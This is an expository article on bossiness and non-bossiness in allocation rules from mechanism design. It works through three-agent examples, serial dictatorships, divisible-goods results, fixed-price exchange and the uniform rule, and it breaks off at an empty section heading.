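# Bossiness in allocation rules

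## Allocation rules and the definition of bossiness

An allocation rule is a fixed procedure that turns people's reported preferences into a decision about who gets what. Housing offices use such rules to assign apartments, school districts to place pupils, and auctioneers to sell paintings. A rule is bossy if some participant can change what others receive, without changing its own share, by changing only its own reported preferences. *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points* (Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, 1981) introduced the property, and economists have since assumed its absence, non-bossiness, in many theorems about which rules can meet which requirements. The term describes the rule rather than the participants, and an example with three people and three objects is enough to illustrate it.

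### Agents, profiles and rules

Suppose three agents, numbered 1, 2 and 3, must each receive exactly one of three indivisible objects, a, x and b, and no money changes hands. Every agent has strict preferences, meaning that it ranks the objects without ties. The list "x, b, a" describes an agent that likes x best and a least. Each agent cares only about which object it receives.

A profile is a list of reported rankings, one for each agent. Three objects can be ranked in six ways, so three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. An allocation is a full list of who gets what, and an agent's allotment is what that agent gets. With three agents and three objects, there are six possible allocations. A rule, which many papers call a "mechanism", is a function that picks one allocation for each profile. If R is a profile and f a rule, then $f(R)$ is the allocation at R and $f_i(R)$ is agent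 i's allotment in it. Even this small setting has $6^{216}$ different rules, a number with 169 digits, and few of them are worth studying. Theorists therefore narrow the set by listing properties that a good rule should have.

The serial dictatorship is the most familiar rule for problems of this kind. Agents choose one after another in a fixed order, each taking its favourite among the remaining objects. In practice, they may submit their rankings and have a clerk or a program choose for them. For example, suppose the order is 1, 2, 3, agent 1 reports the ranking a, x, b, and agents 2 and 3 both report x, b, a. Agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets x, and agent 3 gets b, although agents 2 and 3 reported the same ranking.

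This rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can get a better allotment by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. An agent's report does not affect which objects remain when its turn comes, only which of them it gets, and it gets the best one by reporting truthfully. The rule is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Agent 1 already holds its favourite object, so any change that does not hurt agent 1 must leave it with that object. Agent 2 holds its favourite of the rest, so the change must also leave agent 2's object the same, and so on through the last agent.

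Neither property implies the other. If a rule ignores all reports and always gives a to agent 1, x to agent 2 and b to agent 3, no agent can gain by lying. But the rule is inefficient, because when agent 1 prefers x to a and agent 2 prefers a to x, both would gain from a swap. Feng and Coreno (2026), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, construct an efficient rule under which an agent can gain by lying. With three agents, the rule must give agent 1 its first choice and agent 2 one of its top two. Among the allocations that do this, it picks the one with the most first choices, then, in a tie, the one with the most second choices, and it settles any remaining tie in favour of the lower-numbered agents.

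Let agents 1 and 3 rank a, x, b and let agent 2 rank x, b, a. Agent 1 gets a. Giving x to agent 2 produces two first choices, while giving x to agent 3 produces only one, so agent 3 gets b, its last choice. Now suppose agent 3 falsely reports the ranking x, a, b. Giving x to either agent then produces two first choices, but giving it to agent 3 also gives agent 2 its second choice. Agent 3 therefore gets x, its true second choice, instead of b.

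Properties are most useful in a characterisation, a theorem that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a stated list of them. The proof must show that every rule in the family has the properties, which is usually routine, and that no other rule has them all, which is usually the hard part. In a standard example, Svensson (1999) proved that a rule for allocating indivisible goods is strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. A rule is neutral if renaming the objects renames them in the outcome and changes nothing else.

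Different lists of axioms can characterise the same family of rules. Feng and Coreno characterise the serial dictatorships without assuming non-bossiness. They assume strategy-proofness, non-wastefulness (no agent prefers an unassigned object to its own) and fair treatment of equals, which requires that, for any two agents, the same one does better at every profile where they report identical rankings.

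Suppose ties always favour agent 1, but agent 3 holds agent 1's favourite object. If agent 3 then copies agent 1's ranking, it must keep the object. Otherwise, if the copied ranking were its true one, it would gain by submitting its original report instead. Agents 1 and 3 now report the same ranking and agent 3 does better, which contradicts the assumption about ties. So agent 1 always gets its favourite, and the same reasoning applies in turn to the rest of the order.

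### The definition

Let $R'_i$ be any other ranking that agent i might report, and let $R_{-i}$ stand for everybody else's reports, which stay fixed. A rule f is non-bossy if, for every profile R, every agent i and every $R'_i$,

$$f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f_i(R) \;\Rightarrow\; f(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f(R).$$

Non-bossiness requires that if agent i's new report leaves its own allotment unchanged, the whole allocation stays unchanged. When agent i's own allotment does change, the condition places no limit on what happens to the others. This is appropriate because agents compete for the same objects, so one agent's report will affect the others under any rule that responds to preferences. A single pair of profiles that violates the condition is enough to make the rule bossy. Mizukami and Wakayama (2005), in *Relationships between Non-Bossiness and Nash Implementability*, call an agent that can cause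 such a violation a boss.

*Non-bossiness* (Thomson 2014), a critical survey of the property, distinguishes two ways to read the formula's two rankings for agent i. One ranking may be the truth and the other a lie, in which case the condition concerns manipulation. Or the agent could sincerely hold either ranking, in which case the condition concerns how an allocation should respond when someone's tastes turn out to be different. The formula is the same on both readings, but an argument that supports the condition on one may not support it on the other.

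Feng and Coreno's counting rule is non-bossy, even though it rewards lying. Suppose an agent changes its report and still gets the same object. The allocations chosen before and after both give the agent this object, and both were available under either report. The new report changes the count of every allocation that gives the agent this object by the same amount, because the object's place in the agent's new ranking is the same in all of them. These allocations therefore stay in the same order, so the rule chooses the same one. Neither non-bossiness nor strategy-proofness implies the other.

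### A rule in which a second choice decides

Feng and Coreno give a very simple bossy rule. Agent 1 picks first. If agent 1 ranks x second, agent 2 picks next and agent 3 last. Otherwise, agent 3 picks next and agent 2 last. With agents 2 and 3 both reporting x, b, a, as before, we can check each of the six reports that agent 1 could make.

| Agent 1 reports | Order of choice | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
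|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, x, b | 1, 2, 3 | a | x | b |
| a, b, x | 1, 3, 2 | a | b | x |
| b, x, a | 1, 2, 3 | b | x | a |
| b, a, x | 1, 3, 2 | b | a | x |
| x, a, b | 1, 3, 2 | x | a | b |
| x, b, a | 1, 3, 2 | x | a | b |

Agent 1 gets a whether it reports the ranking a, x, b or a, b, x. But x goes to agent 2 under the first ranking and to agent 3 under the second. The rule is bossy because agent 1 can change what the others get without changing what it gets itself. The same thing happens when agent 1's favourite is b. When its favourite is x, x cannot be second, so the order is always 1, 3, 2 and the rest of agent 1's ranking has no effect.

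The rule is still strategy-proof. Agent 1 always gets the object it reports as its favourite, so it cannot gain by lying. Agents 2 and 3 cannot affect the order, which depends only on agent 1's report. Given the order, each gets its reported favourite among the remaining objects, as in a serial dictatorship, so neither can gain by lying.

Efficiency follows just as quickly. At every profile the outcome is that of one serial dictatorship or the other, and both are efficient there.

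The special role of x makes this rule non-neutral, but neutral rules can also be bossy. Feng and Coreno point out that Svensson's 1999 paper contains a rule that is strategy-proof, efficient, neutral and bossy. Svensson's theorem would therefore be false without the word "non-bossy". *Who Picks First?* (2026) gives another example, with several objects per agent. One agent receives the object that it ranks first, and its ranking also determines the pools of objects from which the others choose. No object has a special status and no agent gains by lying, but the first agent can change everyone else's pools without changing its own allotment.

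### Bosses and dictators

A serial dictatorship with the order 1, 2, 3 is very unequal, since agent 1 gets its favourite object at every profile and agent 3 takes what the others leave, but it is non-bossy. If an agent changes its report without changing its pick, the agents ahead of it are unaffected because they have already chosen. The agents behind it face the same remaining objects as before and make the same choices, so the allocation does not change.

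Agent 1 gets the same outcome under this serial dictatorship and the second-choice rule at all 216 profiles, so its privileges cannot explain why only the second-choice rule is bossy. Both rules give agent 1 its favourite. The serial dictatorship does not use the rest of agent 1's ranking, while the second-choice rule uses it to decide between the other two agents.

A sequential dictatorship falls between the two. Agents again choose one after another, but who chooses next may depend on what earlier agents took. Suppose agent 2 goes next if agent 1 takes x, and agent 3 goes next if agent 1 takes anything else. Agent 1 can affect what the others get, but only by taking a different object. The rule is non-bossy because the order stays the same whenever agent 1's pick does. If the order also depended on parts of agent 1's ranking that do not affect its pick, the rule could be bossy.

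In ordinary speech, a bossy person is domineering and meddles in other people's affairs. Thomson doubts that the formal property has anything to do with this. An agent in these models cares only about its own allotment, so agent 1 has no motive to favour agent 2 over agent 3. It would have one only if it cared what others consume or enjoyed controlling the process, and the standard models include neither kind of preference. A boss also need not gain anything, as agent 1 holds a under either report. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's illustrative rule gives all the goods to one of two agents depending on the preferences of a third, and this third agent, the boss, always receives nothing.

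### Where the property has no force

When a rule must hand out everything, bossiness requires at least three agents. With only two, agent 2 gets whatever agent 1 does not, so agent 1 cannot change agent 2's allotment without changing its own. Every such two-agent rule is therefore non-bossy, whatever its other merits.

A rule for two agents can be bossy if it is allowed to discard objects. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each receive one of three objects, a, x and b. Agent 1 gets its first choice, agent 2 gets whatever agent 1 ranks second, and the third object is discarded. Neither agent can gain by lying about its preferences. But if agent 1 changes its reported ranking from a, x, b to a, b, x, it still gets a, while agent 2 gets b instead of x.

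That example depends on waste. If the rule is non-wasteful, agent 2 must receive its favourite among the objects that agent 1 does not have, so agent 1's allotment again determines agent 2's. Feng and Coreno find by a different argument that non-bossiness is redundant in their characterisation of sequential dictatorships when there are two agents, but indispensable when there are three or more. As far as Thomson knows, authors have imposed non-bossiness only on problems with at least three agents.

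The property also holds trivially when all agents share one outcome. If a city chooses the site of a hospital and the site stays the same for one resident, it stays the same for all of them. Mizukami and Wakayama credit Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein with this observation, which they state for pure public goods, meaning goods that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, fit this case into the model above by treating collective choice as an allocation problem in which every agent must receive the same object. By contrast, in the problem with three agents and three objects, no two agents may receive the same object, so a rule can let one agent's report swap the other two agents' objects while leaving that agent's own object unchanged.

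This conclusion no longer holds when there are payments. In *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023) consider a common decision, such as the hospital site, together with a separate payment for each agent, and they count the payments as part of what an agent receives. A resident might then change their report in a way that leaves the site and their own payment the same but raises a neighbour's payment, so non-bossiness is a real restriction. They prove that if residents may value the possible sites in any way, a non-bossy rule on which nobody gains by lying must either be dictatorial or always choose between only two outcomes. Other authors who study rules with payments use a variant called allocation non-bossiness, which considers only who gets the goods.

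### Welfare in place of allotments

The definition compares agents' allotments, but it could instead compare how well off the agents are, in the "if" part, the "then" part, or both. With three objects and strict rankings, this makes no difference, because an agent is as well off as before only if it holds the same object. The versions are no longer equivalent once an agent can be indifferent between two different allotments.

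| Version | If agent i's new report leaves this unchanged for i | then this must not change for anyone else | Compared with non-bossiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-bossy | allotment | allotment | |
| Welfare in the conclusion | allotment | welfare | weaker |
| Welfare in the hypothesis | welfare | allotment | stronger |
| Welfare non-bossy | welfare | welfare | neither stronger nor weaker |

If the conclusion of non-bossiness concerns welfare, an agent's report may change other agents' allotments as long as nobody's welfare changes. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) gives an example. Agents 1 and 2 own houses of the same type, agent 3 owns a house of a different type, and each agent cares only about the type it lives in. Everybody keeps their own house, except that agents 1 and 2 exchange theirs whenever agent 3 reports that it prefers their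 type. Agent 3's report therefore changes the other agents' houses but not its own, so the rule is bossy in terms of allotments. Since the exchanged houses are of the same type, nobody's welfare ever depends on anybody's report.

Non-bossiness is a much stronger requirement if its hypothesis is that the agent's welfare, rather than its allotment, stays the same. Suppose that agent 1's new report moves it from one bundle to another that it likes equally well. If the total to be shared is fixed and the rule hands out all of it, the others must now share a different total, so they cannot all keep the same allotments. As Thomson observes, a rule that satisfies the condition can therefore almost never move an agent between two equally good bundles.

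When both parts of the definition are stated in terms of welfare, the "if" part applies more often than in the original definition and the "then" part requires less. The rule that exchanges identical houses is bossy but welfare non-bossy. A small change to the example gives a rule that is non-bossy but not welfare non-bossy. Suppose houses a1 and a2 are of the same type, b is of another, and only agent 1's report affects the allocation. If agent 1 reports that it prefers the first type, agents 1, 2 and 3 get a1, a2 and b. If it reports that it prefers the type of b, they get a2, b and a1. The rule is non-bossy because agent 1's own house changes whenever its report changes the allocation. But agent 1 is equally well off in a1 and a2, while agents 2 and 3 trade types, so the rule is not welfare non-bossy.

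Such ties arise readily when agents share something more divisible than houses. *The Division Problem of Chances* (Ramezanian, 2024) studies agents that each have an ideal lottery over tasks and judge any other lottery by its distance from the ideal, summed across tasks. Take a worker whose ideal chances for four tasks are 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The lotteries (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2) are both 0.2 away from the ideal, so the worker is indifferent between them. The paper describes a family of rules that may assign different lotteries, but each agent is equally far from its ideal under every rule in the family. It therefore characterises the family only up to welfare.

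Any version with welfare in its hypothesis is ambiguous, because agent i has an old and a new reported ranking, and its allotments before and after the change may be equally good by one but not by the other. Thomson distinguishes a stricter requirement, which applies when the agent is indifferent by either ranking, from a milder one, which applies only when it is indifferent by both. According to Thomson, Ritz introduced the milder version in 1983 as "non-corruptibility". Thomson also reports that Berga and Moreno later called it "weak non-bossiness" and used "non-bossiness" for the stricter welfare version, rather than for the condition on allotments that Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein had defined.

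## Dividing goods that can be split

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness while studying goods that can be split in any proportion, such as rice and beans. Suppose several agents must share a fixed amount of each good, called the total endowment, without using money. An allotment is now a bundle, meaning an amount of each good. Most theorems in this setting assume that preferences over bundles are "classical", meaning continuous (a tiny change in a bundle never causes a jump in how good it is), strictly monotonic (more of any good is better) and strictly convex (a mixture of two different but equally good bundles is better than either).

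### A boss that receives nothing

In Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's 1981 rule, agent 1 always gets nothing, and its preferences decide whether agent 2 or agent 3 receives the total endowment. The criterion can be arbitrary. For example, agent 2 might receive everything if agent 1 prefers 2 kg of rice and 1 kg of beans to 1 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans, and agent 3 otherwise.

The rule is strategy-proof because no agent can gain by lying. Agent 1 gets nothing regardless of what it reports, and the reports of agents 2 and 3 do not affect the allocation.

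It is also efficient. If agent 2 holds everything, any other allocation takes some rice or beans away from agent 2, which makes agent 2 worse off because it always prefers more. The same is true when agent 3 holds everything.

In this literature, a dictatorial rule gives the whole endowment to the same agent at every profile. The 1981 rule is not dictatorial, because agents 2 and 3 each receive everything at some profiles. It is bossy, because agent 1 can switch the whole endowment from one to the other while still receiving nothing itself.

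Few people would want to use this rule. Thomson objects that a small change in one agent's tastes can redirect all the goods, and that somebody always ends up with everything. But the rule combines strategy-proofness and efficiency without a dictator, which is impossible with only two agents.

### Why two agents cannot avoid a dictator

Zhou proved in 1991 that, with two agents and classical preferences, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, show that this holds even when preferences are restricted to a much smaller class.

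Suppose there is 1 unit of rice and a fixed amount of beans. Agent i's utility from $x_i$ of rice and $y_i$ of beans is $\theta_i\sqrt{x_i} + y_i$, where $\theta_i$ is a positive number that measures its taste for rice. Suppose also that the rule always gives both agents some of each good. Efficiency then requires that an extra gram of rice be worth the same to both, so $\theta_1/\sqrt{x_1} = \theta_2/\sqrt{x_2}$. Since the two amounts of rice add up to 1,

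$$\sqrt{x_1} = \frac{\theta_1}{S}, \qquad \sqrt{x_2} = \frac{\theta_2}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2}.$$

Strategy-proofness now determines the beans. If agent 1 could gain by slightly exaggerating its taste for rice, it would do so, so the extra rice must cost it exactly as much in beans as the rice is worth to it:

$$\theta_1 \frac{\partial \sqrt{x_1}}{\partial \theta_1} + \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial \theta_1} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; y_1 = \frac{\theta_2^2}{S} + h_1(\theta_2).$$

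The term $h_1$ can depend only on agent 2's report. By the same reasoning, $y_2 = \theta_1^2/S + h_2(\theta_1)$. The two amounts of beans add up to $S + h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1)$, which must equal the fixed supply at every profile. So $S$ would have to be the sum of a function of $\theta_1$ and a function of $\theta_2$. For any such sum, the values at (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same total as those at (3, 3) and (4, 4). But the first total is 5 + 5 = 10 and the second is $3\sqrt{2} + 4\sqrt{2}$, or about 9.9, so $S$ is not such a sum.

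An efficient and strategy-proof rule must therefore sometimes leave an agent without one of the goods. Goswami and colleagues show that, with two agents, only dictatorships are efficient and strategy-proof once these cases are included. With more agents, it is still true that no efficient and strategy-proof rule always gives everybody some of every good, but rules like the 1981 one become possible, under which two of three agents get nothing.

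### From two agents to many

Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, showed that if there are at least two goods, and at least as many goods as agents, every efficient and strategy-proof rule gives the total endowment to a single agent at each preference profile. The recipient may differ between profiles, so Momi calls such rules alternately dictatorial. The theorem holds when agents may have any classical preferences, and also when those preferences must be smooth (no kinks in their indifference curves) and homothetic (scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes which is better).

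The condition on the number of goods comes from the method of proof. With homothetic preferences, the prices that go with an efficient allocation determine the ratio in which each agent consumes the goods, but not the amounts. Suppose there are 4 units each of rice and beans, and two agents consume them in the ratios 2:1 and 1:2. Only the bundles (8/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 8/3) use up everything. If a third agent consumes in the ratio 1:1, many sets of bundles use up everything, including (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The proof works only if the ratios determine the whole allocation, which requires at least as many goods as agents. A later proof removes the condition, so the conclusion holds for any number of agents and goods.

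With three agents, the only efficient and strategy-proof alternatives to dictatorship are rules of the 1981 type. Momi (2013) proved in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents* that the allocation under such a rule depends only on the preferences of one agent, who always gets nothing. Zhou had conjectured that, for any number of agents, every efficient and strategy-proof rule that isn't dictatorial leaves some agent with nothing in all cases. Kato and Ohseto refuted this in 2002 with a rule for four or more agents under which any agent can receive everything.

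A rule with this property is easy to construct for four agents. It uses the earlier test to classify agents 1, 2 and 3 as preferring either rice or beans.

| Who receives everything | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 prefers rice and 3 prefers beans |
| Agent 2 | 3 prefers rice and 1 prefers beans |
| Agent 3 | 1 prefers rice and 2 prefers beans |
| Agent 4 | 1, 2 and 3 all prefer the same good |

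At every profile, exactly one of the conditions holds. No agent can gain by lying, because its own report does not appear in the condition under which it wins. The rule is efficient because one agent always holds everything. It is also bossy. When agents 1, 2 and 3 all prefer rice, agent 4 receives everything. If agent 1 reports a preference for beans instead, it still gets nothing, but agent 2 receives everything.

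Dictatorships are the only non-bossy rules of this kind. Suppose agent 1 receives everything at some profile, and the agents then change their reports one at a time. If another agent changes its report, it cannot receive everything, since it would then have gained by lying at the earlier profile. It still gets nothing, so by non-bossiness the whole allocation stays the same. If agent 1 changes its report, it cannot lose everything, since an agent with the new preferences would then gain by submitting the old report. Agent 1 therefore keeps the whole endowment after each change, and because a series of such changes can reach any profile, it receives everything at every profile.

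Momi had already shown in 2013 that efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rules are dictatorial. Goswami and colleagues prove this for any class of preferences that includes those in the calculation above, if the rule also responds continuously to the taste parameters. The result fails under some restrictions on preferences. Goswami and colleagues cite Nicolò, who showed in 2004 that a rule can be efficient and strategy-proof without a dictator when agents want goods only in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes.

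Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein showed, without assuming efficiency, that a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule behaves like a serial dictatorship at profiles where it responds smoothly to preferences. The agents form a hierarchy at such a profile, and a small change in one agent's preferences can affect only its own allotment and those of agents below it.

### Trading at fixed prices

The rules so far divide a common stock of goods. If each agent instead owns some goods at the start, it is natural to require that no agent end up worse off than if it had kept its own goods. Rules that give everything to one agent fail this requirement. In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Jackson and Barbera (1995) therefore dropped the requirement of efficiency and asked which strategy-proof rules remain. They found that these rules amount to trade at a finite number of prices chosen in advance.

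Suppose two agents each own 5 kg of rice and 5 kg of beans, and the rule lets them exchange the two goods only one for one. At this rate, agent 1 would like to buy 2 kg of rice and agent 2 would like to sell 3 kg, so they trade the smaller amount, 2 kg. Agent 1 has what it wants. Agent 2 cannot increase the trade by asking for more, and asking for less than 2 kg would take it further from its ideal. The outcome is inefficient because agent 2 would sell a little more rice for slightly fewer beans per kilogram, and agent 1 would buy it. Jackson and Barbera show that the inefficiency persists even in economies with many agents.

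With n agents and two goods, the rule can have up to n − 1 different prices, because trade requires at least one agent on each side. *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (Tierney, 2021) describes precisely how they work. The k-th price applies when exactly k agents want, at that price, at least as much of good 1 as they already own. Everybody trades at the price that applies. If one side wants to trade more than the other, the agents on that side who cannot trade as much as they want all trade the same amount.

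These are the only rules that are strategy-proof, voluntary (no agent ends up worse off than if it had kept its own goods), anonymous (only the reports matter, not who submits them), non-bossy and "tie-free", meaning that an agent is indifferent between two reports only if they give it the same bundle.

With three or more agents, non-bossiness excludes any rule under which one agent, the moderator, never trades but sets the price for the others. Suppose agent 1 always keeps its 5 kg of each good, while its preferences determine whether agents 2 and 3 trade rice for beans at one for one or at two for one. Nobody can gain by lying, and nobody ends up worse off than at the start. This rule is not anonymous, since agent 1 has a special role, but Tierney points out that anonymity would not exclude a rule that selects the moderator by its preferences rather than its name. Jackson and Barbera also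 use non-bossiness to show that groups of agents cannot profit by lying together.

Tierney assumes non-bossiness only for agents who do not trade, which is enough to exclude such moderators. The theorem also requires the rule to be continuous and to need only finitely many numbers from each agent. Trade still takes place at no more than n − 1 prices, but agents who do trade can now be bossy. Suppose one agent wants to sell 10 units and three others want to buy 2, 6 and 8. Equal rationing would give the buyers 2, 4 and 4. Under some of Tierney's rules, each buyer's preferences also determine a cap, no lower than the amount that buyer wants, on what every buyer may purchase. If the first buyer's cap is 3, the buyers get 2, 3 and 3. If its cap is 10 and the others' caps are high enough not to matter, the first buyer still gets 2 but the others get 4 each.

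### A bossy competitive market

In a competitive market, prices adjust until the total amount of each good that agents want equals the amount available. Such a market is efficient but not strategy-proof, because an agent can sometimes move the price in its favour by misreporting what it wants. Thomson shows that the market can also be bossy.

Three agents each own 5 kg of rice and 5 kg of beans. Each agent's utility is its amount of rice plus a value that depends on its amount of beans. At first, agent 1 values an extra kilogram of beans at 1 kg of rice when it has 5 kg of beans. For example, its utility could be $x + 5\ln y$ for x kg of rice and y kg of beans. Agent 2 values each of its first three kilograms of beans at more than 2 kg of rice and each further kilogram at less than 1 kg. Agent 3's valuation drops in the same way after its seventh kilogram.

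At a price of 1 kg of rice per kilogram of beans, agent 1 wants 5 kg of beans, agent 2 wants 3 kg and agent 3 wants 7 kg. These add up to the 15 kg available, so the market is in equilibrium. On a graph with rice on the horizontal axis, the agents' options lie on a line through (5, 5) with slope −1.

Now suppose agent 1 comes to like beans more, and its utility becomes $x + 10\ln y$. At the old price it would want more than 5 kg of beans, so the price rises to 2 kg of rice per kg of beans, where agent 1 again wants exactly 5 kg. Agents 2 and 3 still want 3 and 7 kg, because their valuations change so sharply at those amounts. The line through (5, 5) now has slope −1/2.

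| | Slope −1 (rice, beans) | Slope −1/2 (rice, beans) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Agent 2 | (7, 3) | (9, 3) |
| Agent 3 | (3, 7) | (1, 7) |

Agent 2 trades away 2 kg of beans in both cases, but receives 4 kg of rice for them instead of 2. Agent 3 supplies the extra 2 kg. Agent 1 keeps what it owned, so the change in its preferences affects everyone except itself.

If agents 2 and 3 were alone, any price between 1 and 2 would clear the market, because neither agent's demand for beans would change within that range. Agent 1's preferences determine which of these prices prevails. Agent 1's role is much like the moderator's in the fixed-price example, except that nobody designed the market to give agent 1 that role.

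The example depends on the kinks in the preferences of agents 2 and 3. If their valuations fell gradually, both would want fewer beans at a higher price. With agent 1 still at 5 kg, some beans would be left over, so the price could not change without changing agent 1's allotment. This is why Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, who argued that simple rules such as the competitive one are non-bossy, discussed the importance of smoothness.

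It also matters that agent 1 does not trade. With two goods, the price line of an agent who trades must pass through both its original and final bundles. Two points determine a line, so if neither bundle changes, the price cannot change either. With three or more goods, prices can change while both bundles stay affordable, and Thomson leaves open whether this is possible when the equilibrium is unique.

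### Sharing a single good

Non-bossiness is much easier to satisfy when there is only one good to share and nobody wants an unlimited amount of it. Suppose three workers must divide 12 hours of work. Each has an ideal number of hours and likes an amount less the further it falls below or rises above that ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

The uniform rule gives everybody their ideal amount, subject to a common limit. If the ideal amounts add up to at least the total, the limit is a maximum, and otherwise it is a minimum. Writing $t_i$ for agent i's ideal amount and $\lambda$ for the limit, the rule gives agent i

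$$u_i = \begin{cases} \min\{t_i, \lambda\} & \text{if the ideal amounts add up to at least the total,} \\ \max\{t_i, \lambda\} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the allotments use up the total. If the workers' ideals are 2, 6 and 8 hours, they want 16 hours between them and only 12 are available. A limit of 5 gives them 2, 5 and 5, which add up to 12. If the ideals were 1, 2 and 6, there would be 3 hours more than they want. A minimum of 3 would give them 3, 3 and 6.

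In the first case, the worker whose ideal is 2 cannot gain by lying. The other two want more than 5 hours but cannot get them by asking for more, and asking for less can only reduce their share. The allocation is efficient because nobody has more than their ideal, so giving one worker more hours would take wanted hours from another.

To see that the uniform rule is non-bossy, suppose an agent changes its report but receives the same amount. The others must then share the same total as before. If this total is less than the sum of their ideals, each gets its ideal or the common maximum, whichever is smaller, and only one set of allotments of this form adds up to the total. If the total is greater than the sum of their ideals, the same argument applies with a minimum instead of a maximum, and if it equals the sum, each gets its ideal. The others' allotments therefore depend only on their own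 ideals and the amount left for them, neither of which has changed. For example, if the worker whose ideal is 8 reports 7 instead, the allotments are still 2, 5 and 5.

The argument shows that the uniform rule has a stronger property called consistency. If some agents leave with their allotments and the rule is applied again to the remaining agents and amount, each remaining agent gets the same allotment as before. Thomson notes that consistent rules are always non-bossy. If an agent changes its report but its own allotment stays the same, the agents who remain after it leaves face the same problem under either report, so they must receive the same allotments.

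The uniform rule also illustrates Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's finding about hierarchies. With ideals of 2, 6 and 8, a small change in the first worker's ideal changes everybody's hours, while small changes in the other two ideals have no effect. But if the first worker's ideal were 8 and the second's were 2, the second worker would have the influence instead. A rule can have a hierarchy at each profile without favouring any particular agent overall.

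Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, recall two characterisations of the uniform rule, neither of which assumes non-bossiness. Sprumont proved in 1991 that it is the only efficient, strategy-proof and anonymous rule for single-peaked preferences. Ching proved in 1994 that anonymity can be replaced with equal treatment of agents with identical preferences.

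Without a fairness condition, bossy rules are possible again. Suppose worker 1 always gets its ideal. Worker 2 chooses next if worker 1 would rather work 0 hours than 12, and otherwise worker 3 does. That worker gets its ideal or whatever is left, if that is less, and the last worker takes the remainder. With ideals of 2, 6 and 8, workers 1, 2 and 3 get either 2, 6 and 4 hours or 2, 2 and 8, depending on a comparison that has no effect on worker 1's own hours. The rule is efficient and strategy-proof.

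### Ideal amounts without single peaks

Preferences over a single good may have one best amount without being single-peaked. Arribillaga and Bonifacio give the example of a farmer who loses a subsidy if water use falls within a certain range. The farmer might prefer an amount just below or just above that range to any amount inside it.

Under the uniform rule, the only part of an agent's own preferences that affects its allotment is its ideal amount. Arribillaga and Bonifacio call this property "own-peak-onliness". They prove that if there are more than two agents, and agents can have any preferences with a single best amount, no rule is efficient, own-peak-only and non-bossy at once.

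Suppose such a rule exists, and apply it to 12 hours when every agent's ideal is 8. At most one agent can receive exactly 8 hours, since two would need 16. The agents who do not receive 8 therefore share at least 4 hours, and there are at least two of them. Choose two, including one that receives a positive amount.

We can change the preferences of one of the two agents so that its ideal is still 8 but its current amount is its worst. Its allotment stays the same because its ideal has not changed, and by non-bossiness so does everybody else's. We can do the same for the other agent. Both now hold their worst amounts, so moving a few minutes from the one with a positive amount to the other makes both better off and affects nobody else. The allocation is therefore inefficient, which contradicts the assumption.

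Arribillaga and Bonifacio's own proof sets every ideal equal to the whole endowment. It does not cover a rule that gives everything to one agent in this case, because the other two agents then have nothing to exchange. Choosing an ideal between half the endowment and all of it extends the proof to such a rule.

The argument fails for single-peaked preferences. An agent who has 4 and whose ideal is 8 must find 3 worse than 4, so 4 cannot be its worst amount. If two agents both have less than their ideal, any transfer between them hurts the giver.

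Arribillaga and Bonifacio then replace efficiency with unanimity, the weaker requirement that everybody receive their ideal whenever the ideals add up to the total. One rule that satisfies it gives everybody an equal share in all other cases. This rule is bossy with three agents, although they describe it as non-bossy. If 12 hours are available and the ideals are 2, 4 and 6, each agent gets its ideal. If the second agent reports an ideal of 5 instead, the ideals no longer add up to 12 and everybody gets 4. The second agent gets 4 hours either way, but the others go from 2 and 6 to 4 each.

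## Why a bossy rule can be manipulated by pairs and groups

Strategy-proofness protects a rule only against agents who act alone. Under the second-choice rule, agent 1 picks first, and its second choice decides which of the other two picks next. Suppose agent 1's true ranking is a, x, b, and agents 2 and 3 both have the ranking x, b, a. If everyone reports truthfully, agent 2 gets x and agent 3 gets b. But agent 3 can ask agent 1 to report a, b, x instead. If agent 1 agrees, it still gets a, and agent 3 gets x.

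Thomson points out that such a plan is especially safe when the rule is strategy-proof. Agent 1 gets a whether it lies or not. Agent 3 reports truthfully, which remains its best report even if agent 1 breaks the agreement.

### Strong and weak protection against groups

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport its preferences in a way that helps at least one member and hurts none. The second-choice rule is not group strategy-proof because agents 1 and 3 can do this even if only one of them lies.

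A rule is weakly group strategy-proof if no group can misreport so that every member gains. The second-choice rule satisfies this condition. Agent 1 always gets its favourite object, so it can never gain and cannot belong to such a group. If only agents 2 and 3 misreport, they cannot both gain, because whichever picks first already gets its preferred object of the two that agent 1 leaves. A bossy rule can therefore be weakly group strategy-proof, a general point that Thomson credits to Sönmez and Switzer (2013).

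Which of the two definitions to use depends on whether an agent with nothing to gain might still help someone else. The weak version assumes that such an agent will not help, while the strong version allows for friendship, a returned favour or a payment that the model leaves out.

### The equivalence theorem

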